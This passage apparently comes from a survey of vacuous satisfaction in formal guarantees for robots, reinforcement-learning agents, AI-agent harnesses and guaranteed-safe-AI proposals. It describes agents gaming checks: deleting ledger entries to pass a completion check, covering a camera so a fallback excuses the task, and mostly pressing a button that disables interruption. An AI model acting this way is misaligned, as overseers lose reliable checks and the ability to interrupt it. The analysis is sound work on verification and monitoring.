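In the robot and door example, a search for traps with "the robot is in B" as the goal would reject the blocking robot. It would also reject the robot that steps back once and then returns to S for good, because no path leads from there to B. Here the search improves on an ordinary vacuity check, which the second robot passes.

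However, the audit tests only whether a path to the goal exists. Suppose another robot stands at S and steps back only when someone switches on a lamp. That robot would pass the audit even if nobody ever touches the lamp. Similarly, the supervisor can log a failed grasp, try again and fail again forever without violating the weakened guarantee or failing the audit.

Conner and colleagues flew their quadcopter more than a dozen times, using controllers with the weakened guarantee that had passed the audit. During several flights the tracking system briefly lost the drone, the flight skill reported failure, and the supervisor logged the failure and landed the drone as intended. These flights tested how audited controllers handle failures, but did not test a controller that gives up. The auditor's goal for the quadcopter was also "finished or failed", so a controller that could always reach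 an aborted mission could pass.

All the specifications came from one group's software and a handful of tasks, so we can't infer from the results how often other engineers' robots would give up. But the mistake is easy to make, because the memory variable fixes a real fault in the simpler assumption. Conner and colleagues call it "the natural repair".

### Learned policies that avoid the obligation

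A reinforcement-learning policy is a rule, learned from rewards, for choosing actions. Researchers increasingly use temporal formulas to define those rewards or to evaluate the trained policy, and they usually report how often the policy satisfies the formula. Bacchiani (2026) argues in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* that this rate does not show why the formula was satisfied.

His main example is FrozenLake, a standard game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. He marks one square "act" and another "reset", and uses the formula

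F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The last clause requires an agent that steps on "act" to step on "reset" then or later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One visits "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward.

To tell the two paths apart, Bacchiani uses the replacement test from model checking. Replacing "reset" with false turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids "act" still satisfies the strengthened formula, so "reset" made no difference on that path. The other path violates it, so "reset" mattered there.

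A policy may take different paths on different runs, so Bacchiani turns this test into a conditional vacuity score:

V = Pr(a run satisfies the strengthened formula, given that it satisfies the original).

A score of 1 means the clause never mattered on a successful run, and 0 means it always did. The score is undefined if the policy never succeeds.

The score improves on the ordinary vacuity check, which accepts a system if the clause matters on even one trace. In the earlier example of the robot that steps back once, suppose that the door opens immediately in one run out of ten, and then keeps opening. Bacchiani's runs are finite, but if we extend the score to endless runs, "robot in B" scores 0.9, because the robot blocks the door in nine successful runs out of ten. However, the score requires probabilities for what the environment does, which a model checker doesn't need.

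A high score may be due to the environment, so Bacchiani also computes an environmental floor, the lowest score any policy could get while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. If the floor is 1, no policy that meets this threshold could have made the clause matter. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, so an agent that avoids "act" could have done otherwise and still met the threshold.

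### How the reward affects a clause's role

Bacchiani trained policies with three kinds of reward. The first was the ordinary task reward, which does not depend on the formula. The second was given only at the end of a run, if the run satisfied the formula. The third added a term for intermediate progress towards satisfying it. He then compared each policy's vacuity score with the average for other policies that did about equally well on both the formula and the task.

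In FrozenLake, with 50 training runs for each reward, policies rewarded only at the end scored on average 0.24 above comparable policies, while those trained with the progress term scored 0.17 below. Policies trained on the ordinary task reward showed no clear difference. The choice of reward therefore affected whether agents took on the obligation, even among agents that looked equally successful.

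An agent that avoids "act" isn't faulty for that reason, just as the machine that never overheats isn't. But nobody has seen what the agent does after stepping on "act", and Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force it to step there. His evidence for the effect of the reward comes from this one small grid, which has squares and a clause that are not part of the standard game.

Other tasks gave different results, which he sorts into six regimes.

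| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use the clause differently, depending on the reward | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role under every reward | In a taxi game, every policy avoided the situation that triggers a maintenance visit |
| Attenuation | The role varies, but not with the reward | In an office game, agents could collect coffee or mail first, and each order went unused in about half the policies |
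| Trade-off | The task reward and the formula favor different policies | With the task reward alone, 47 of 50 agents pressed a button that disables interruption |
| Learnability split | Only some rewards reliably produce a policy that satisfies the formula | In one grid, the progress term worked in 28 of 28 runs and the other rewards in none |
| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining is not a valid test | Many published specifications |

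Only some of these regimes involve vacuous satisfaction. The agents that pressed the button violated the formula, and an agent that collects the coffee first has no reason to also use the other order. The label "invariance" also needs care. Bacchiani attributes the taxi result to the environment, but the result rests on five training runs for each reward, and the agents may have agreed because they shared a learning algorithm. A floor of 1 would be stronger evidence.

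### Why retraining without the clause can mislead

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, training again and comparing the two policies can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. Suppose a policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1. Every run that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one, so this policy is optimal for both if the reward depends only on whether a run satisfies the formula. Bacchiani also proves that the progress term he uses doesn't change which policies are optimal.

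In FrozenLake, we could drop the reset clause to weaken the formula, then train again. An agent that avoids "act" and one that visits "act" and then "reset" are both perfect under either formula. If training with the two formulas produces different agents, the learning algorithm may just have found different ones among those that are equally good. If it produces the same agent, the clause may still have had an effect that this comparison can't detect.

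A valid comparison needs objectives that no single policy can satisfy. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit "act" and 50 to avoid it, and every agent learned its objective. The two groups' behavior differed far more than chance would explain, which shows that the method can detect a large influence. The comparison doesn't measure the reset clause's influence, because neither objective contains that clause.

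He also examined 173 published specifications: 149 formulas from DeepLTL, a method for training agents to follow temporal formulas, and 24 tasks that use reward machines, automata that define when an agent earns a reward. These contain 4,526 places where one could try to weaken a part, of which 631, about 14%, passed his preliminary screen. In many of the others, weakening one part gives the same formula as weakening another, so he couldn't determine from the experiment which part mattered.

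The 86% figure is how often a simple retraining experiment would be badly designed, not the share of specifications or clauses that are vacuous. Bacchiani trained no policies on the specifications.

### Completion checks that pass on nothing

An AI agent needs a harness, the software that runs the language model, gives it tools and determines when a step is done. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, point out that in the dominant agent frameworks a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished. They replace this with a loop in which the agent works, a separate check, which the agent can't change, determines whether the work is acceptable, and a fixed budget limits the number of attempts.

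Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes when the files it is meant to examine are missing or empty. An agent can then pass the check and finish on its first attempt by deleting its work.

In one of their own loops, an agent had to repair a ledger whose entries didn't add up. The check tested whether debits equaled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both tests, since zero equals zero and there are no transactions without a category. The second test is another case of antecedent failure, because it means "if something is a transaction, it has a category" and an empty ledger has no transactions. Like the blocking robot, the agent can cause this failure itself, here by deleting every entry. The instructions forbade deleting entries, but the check didn't test whether the agent had obeyed.

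In another loop, the check itself created the gap. It was meant to catch invented legal citations by searching the document for citations to a list of known law reports and testing each one it found. If an invented case cited a report that wasn't on the list, the search didn't find it, so the check had nothing to reject and passed the document.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous checks in a set of 57 loops drawn from their catalogue of 69, all in code that reviewers had already approved. They explain that each line of such a check is correct when read alone, and the fault appears only when one considers an empty collection. They also found the same fault in 14 of their own tests, including three security tests that still passed after someone disabled the feature they tested.

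The fix is to check first that the work exists. The ledger loop now keeps a list of the original transactions and checks that none are missing, which also catches an agent that deletes only some of them.

The researchers tested the repaired checks by deliberately damaging finished work and counting how often a check still accepted it. The checks accepted none of 209 damaged versions, but the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find and repair the checks' faults, so this result was little evidence of how the checks would handle other kinds. When the researchers introduced new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the damaged versions.

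Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish vacuity from self-attestation, in which the work exists but the agent being checked supplies the value that the check uses. Testing that the work exists doesn't help in that case. The check has to get the value from a source the agent doesn't control.

A reported failure can also be vacuous. In one loop, the harness withheld a setting that the agent's program needed, so the program exited on every attempt without doing anything. The loop used up all its attempts and stopped, as if the agent had tried and failed, and the log did not distinguish the two cases.

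The 47 faults could each let an agent pass without doing the work, but the count doesn't measure how many agents passed this way. The faults also come from one small team's catalogue, so the high share may reflect that team's habits. Bhardwaj and colleagues say the number describes their own checks, and they have released their tools so that others can measure their own.

### Specifications written by language models

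Language models can now do the synthesis itself. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a model proposes a circuit for a temporal specification, a model checker tests it, and the model tries to repair any error. GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 problems from the annual synthesis competition this way, while the best dedicated tool solved 1,297. A circuit that satisfies its specification by making the environment assumption false would still count as a solution, as it would for a dedicated tool.

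The same method can start from a description in ordinary language, which the model first translates into a formal specification. This adds the risk that the model will write a requirement that is vacuously true. Few studies have measured how often this happens.

In *LASA*, Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) describe a system that uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to read a chip's documentation and write security properties for it. They compare it with eleven earlier systems that use language models for similar work, and report that none of them checks for vacuity.

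The model wrote 450 properties for eight designs. Ankireddy and colleagues judged 377 of them correct and relevant. The vacuity check removed 20 of those, or about 5%, leaving 357. They don't give a vacuity rate for the 73 properties they had already rejected, so the rate for all 450 could be higher or lower.

The check is also questionable. The published prompts ask the language model to judge its own properties using nine theorems from early research on vacuity. Five of these theorems only state how much computation a problem takes, so a property can't pass or fail them.

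One of their examples is the property that whenever a counter is above 1, it falls by 1 at the next step. This holds vacuously if the counter never gets above 1. Whether it does depends on the circuit, so reading the property isn't enough to detect the problem.

Ankireddy and colleagues also measured coverage, including how much of each design the proofs depended on, and got results between 80% and 92%. This is some evidence that the properties as a group were not vacuous, although the system kept requesting more properties until coverage reached 80%. A set of properties can also have high coverage even if some of them never apply.

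The 5%, IBM's 20% and the 47 faults in 57 loops measure different things. IBM's figure came from first runs, whereas Ankireddy and colleagues counted properties that had already passed a test of correctness, and Bhardwaj and colleagues counted checks that would accept missing work. Bacchiani's score is a share of one policy's successful runs. To compare how common empty passes are in these fields, researchers would have to apply one definition to samples not chosen to illustrate the problem.

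## What a proof about a modelled environment promises for a deployed AI system

The audits described so far concern robots in a few rooms and programs that edit a ledger. Some researchers want formal guarantees for much more capable AI systems, acting in surroundings that nobody can model completely. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known proposal, which has three components:

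- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate. This may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

"Safety" is broader here than in Alpern and Schneider's definition and covers the most important requirements of any kind. The proposal otherwise has the familiar form, in which the world model supplies the assumption, the specification is the guarantee, and the certificate is a promise that the guarantee holds if the assumption does.

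### The case for a conditional promise

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. If a self-driving car covers a million test miles without an intervention, we may infer that it rarely fails, but this assumes that the roads stay as they were during the test. That assumption could become false if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them. A test report need not mention the assumption, whereas a world model has to include some description of how other drivers behave.

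Other people can challenge a written description of the environment. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to list the premises behind their risk estimates, and a regulator can reject any of them. Engineers can also monitor a written assumption while the system runs. A proof covers every case in the model, including those that no tester thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

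Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, concludes in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. If certificates had that legal role, it would matter a great deal what they establish.

### How often the guarantee can fail

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish an abstract guarantee, which concerns a model, from an operational guarantee, which concerns a real system in its real environment. The first implies the second only if the assumptions hold, including the assumption that the model fits the system. So if the proof is correct, every mission on which the guarantee fails is one on which some assumption failed, and therefore

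P(guarantee fails) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails).

Suppose a proof relies on twenty independent assumptions, each of which holds on 99% of missions. All twenty hold together on about 82% of missions (0.99²⁰). The proof establishes that the system meets its guarantee on those missions, but the system could succeed or fail on any of the other 18%.

| Number of assumptions | Each holds on 99% of missions | 99.9% | 99.99% |
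|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |

In practice, assumptions seldom fail independently, since one storm can blind a camera and make the road slippery. With twenty assumptions that each hold on 99% of missions, the share of missions on which all hold is 99% if they always fail together and 80% if no two ever fail on the same mission.

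The guarantee weakens the longer a system runs, just as it does with more assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 37% after 10,000 steps. For a reactive agent that runs forever, the bound approaches zero for any constant ε above zero. Among other measures, they suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before each renewal.

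Relying on a proof requires measuring how often its assumptions fail. To be 95% confident that a system fails at most once in a million missions, we could test it on about three million missions without a failure. With a proof that has twenty assumptions, we would need to show that each assumption fails at most about once in 20 million missions, which takes about 60 million observations of each. The proof is still useful if the assumptions are easier to observe than the system's failures. For example, traffic records and laboratory tests of brakes can supply evidence before the vehicle exists, and they remain relevant when its software changes.

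### Whether a model can cover the open world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that no available model is good enough for such theorems to apply to the AI threats that matter most. His examples include the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

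Biology is harder to model. Dickson reports that in 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He concludes that nobody will soon prove a DNA sequence harmless to people. An early respondent to the essay called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dickson's objection is weak against such guarantees but strong against another of their proposals, an agent that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit.

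Dalrymple and colleagues answer the demand for accuracy by allowing the world model to be an over-approximation. A model for a car, for example, can let a pedestrian move in any direction up to some speed, without predicting where the pedestrian will walk. But a very cautious model may leave the car no safe way to drive.

The claim being proved also determines what a model has to get right. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) discusses systems that learn the rules of a game and then prove results about the learned rules. A proof of the lowest cost of winning carries over to the real game if the model reproduces the game's lowest-cost winning sequences, even if it is wrong elsewhere. A proof that something is impossible carries over if the model covers every move in the game. Most safety requirements are impossibility claims, because they state that no sequence of events leads to harm. Predictive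 accuracy alone is therefore not enough to establish safety. Yu (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions.

The more serious objection is that models omit things. In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter imagines a program that sends only ordinary requests, but one sequence of them triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. A proof that this never happens would need a model of every server the program might contact. Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson also criticizes, replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, and that he aims to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. His approach would involve verifying the server rather than every program that might contact it. This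 makes the modeling problem much smaller, but it doesn't cover the many older systems that nobody designed for verification, and Omohundro expects the transition to be difficult.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of her and not one with a different circuit board. In 2026, advocates still treat this as an open problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal proof as one of several kinds of evidence, and its criteria for the quality of that evidence include how well the verified model matches the implemented system.

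### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The program began in 2024, initially under Dalrymple's direction, and aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

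In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the program that would have trained specialized AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modeling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

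In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. None of these reasons is that the physical world is too hard to model. But the change moves the work to software, where a model can come closest to being complete. There is good evidence that verification helps with software. In an earlier American program, verified components held up when security experts attacked them on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Even the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who thinks the biological proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", broadly favors using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

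Ammann still hopes to reach energy grids, transport and medical devices, but the program ends in 2027. Its existing physical projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will provide some evidence about whether such guarantees work outside software, but less than the program would have provided with the canceled round. Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully.

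### Which assumptions researchers state

Li and colleagues studied the assumptions researchers make in proofs about cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. From 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and safeguards for running systems, they extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, both explicit and implicit, and labeled each by its subject. They developed the labels while reading, revised them until new papers fitted, and had a second person label a sample of 10–20%. They grouped the fourteen labels for assumptions into four categories.

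| Category | Share of labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system, whether it is valid, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Physical laws, limits of motors, starting conditions, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensors and perception |

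Assumptions about sensors and perception make up the smallest category, although a car can't avoid a pedestrian it doesn't detect. Li and colleagues found that papers often left these assumptions vague, even when a guarantee depended on good measurements. Papers also rarely stated assumptions specific to neural networks, and usually treated a network as just another mathematical function. One of the clearer papers assumed that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, which an engineer can test on the actual sensor.

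The survey doesn't establish how often researchers omit assumptions, because nobody has a complete list of the assumptions each proof needs. It also gives no figure for how often anyone checked an assumption against a real system. Li and colleagues caution that some omissions may be due to page limits, and that their findings may not apply to engineering practice. They recommend that researchers state what their guarantees require of sensors and show how the results change as the sensors get worse.

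The papers averaged about four assumptions each, so a vehicle whose designers combined the results of five could easily depend on twenty.

### Operating conditions, monitors and fallbacks

Engineers handle assumptions that sometimes fail by declaring the conditions under which the system may operate, monitoring those conditions, and handing control to a simpler backup when they no longer hold. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the declared conditions cover factors such as the weather, the road layout and the behavior of other road users. Outside those conditions, the car has to meet only a smaller core specification. It needs a backup because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

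If A stands for the main controller's assumptions and B for the backup's, the combined certificate is

(A → full specification) ∧ (B → core specification).

If A and B were the same, the backup's proof would stop applying just when the backup took over. B must therefore be weaker, so that it often holds when A fails. The main controller might assume visible lane markings and predictable pedestrians, while a backup that only brakes to a stop might assume working brakes, enough grip and a safe distance to the car behind. If the backup needs only four of the twenty assumptions in our example, its proof covers core safety on about 96% of missions. If it needs ten, this falls to about 90%.

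The backup can't take over unless the monitor raises an alarm, so it also relies on the monitor's assumptions. The neglected assumptions about sensors are therefore especially important, because a dirty camera could give the main controller wrong information and also prevent the monitor from detecting the problem.

A handover also has to happen while the backup can still succeed, and in the braking example the monitor's warning came too late. The main controller must therefore stay in states from which the backup could take over safely, even while all its own assumptions hold, which may mean always driving more slowly. Any liveness assumption among the declared conditions also needs a time limit so that a monitor can check it.

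Several recent projects take this approach. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup that engineers would certify together. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) uses an agent's performance to work out where its internal world model is reliable, and calls the result a "scoped" audit, not a general guarantee. In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to secure them.

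Declared conditions can bring back the problem of vacuous satisfaction. A delivery car certified only for dry, empty roads could satisfy its certificate in a rainy city by staying parked. We therefore need to know both how a system behaves within its declared conditions and how much of its working time it spends in them.

### Agents that change whether their assumptions hold

The probability that an assumption fails depends partly on the agent. The inequality above holds even for the robot that blocks the door, because its guarantee and its assumption both always fail. Records from a robot that doesn't block the door might show that the door keeps opening on 99% of missions, but this figure would not apply to one that does.

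An agent can have this effect without anyone intending it, as when drivers change their behavior around self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise designers to assume that conditions will change. A more capable agent also has more ways to influence its surroundings, such as persuading people or changing other software's settings. The methods for preventing interference exclude only the influences that the model contains.

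A fallback can even let an agent avoid its task by interfering with its own operating conditions. Suppose a delivery robot covers its camera. Visibility is then outside the declared conditions, so the backup stops the robot safely, and the robot meets both parts of its certificate without delivering anything. To prevent this, the designers could require the robot to leave its operating conditions intact, or use only conditions that it can't affect.

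Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, try to achieve the second by isolating the agent. Their agent runs inside a sealed environment and can act only through a fixed set of tools. Before each action, it must supply a proof that the action satisfies the terms of a contract, and a small program checks the proof. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. An agent that did nothing would satisfy all these terms, so the agency is paid only when its agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained the visa.

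For these guarantees to hold, the parties have to trust the proof checker, the software around it and the descriptions of the tools, and someone is responsible for each of these. They don't have to assume anything about the agent's intentions. But the contract also depends on things that isolating the agent doesn't protect. An AI model chosen in advance rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and the contract treats its rating as correct. If the agency planted flattering reviews, its agent could book a bad hotel and still have a valid proof.

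Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. They argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. However, a dangerous agent's model only has to be right about the plan it carries out, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the agent might choose, in a form that people can check.
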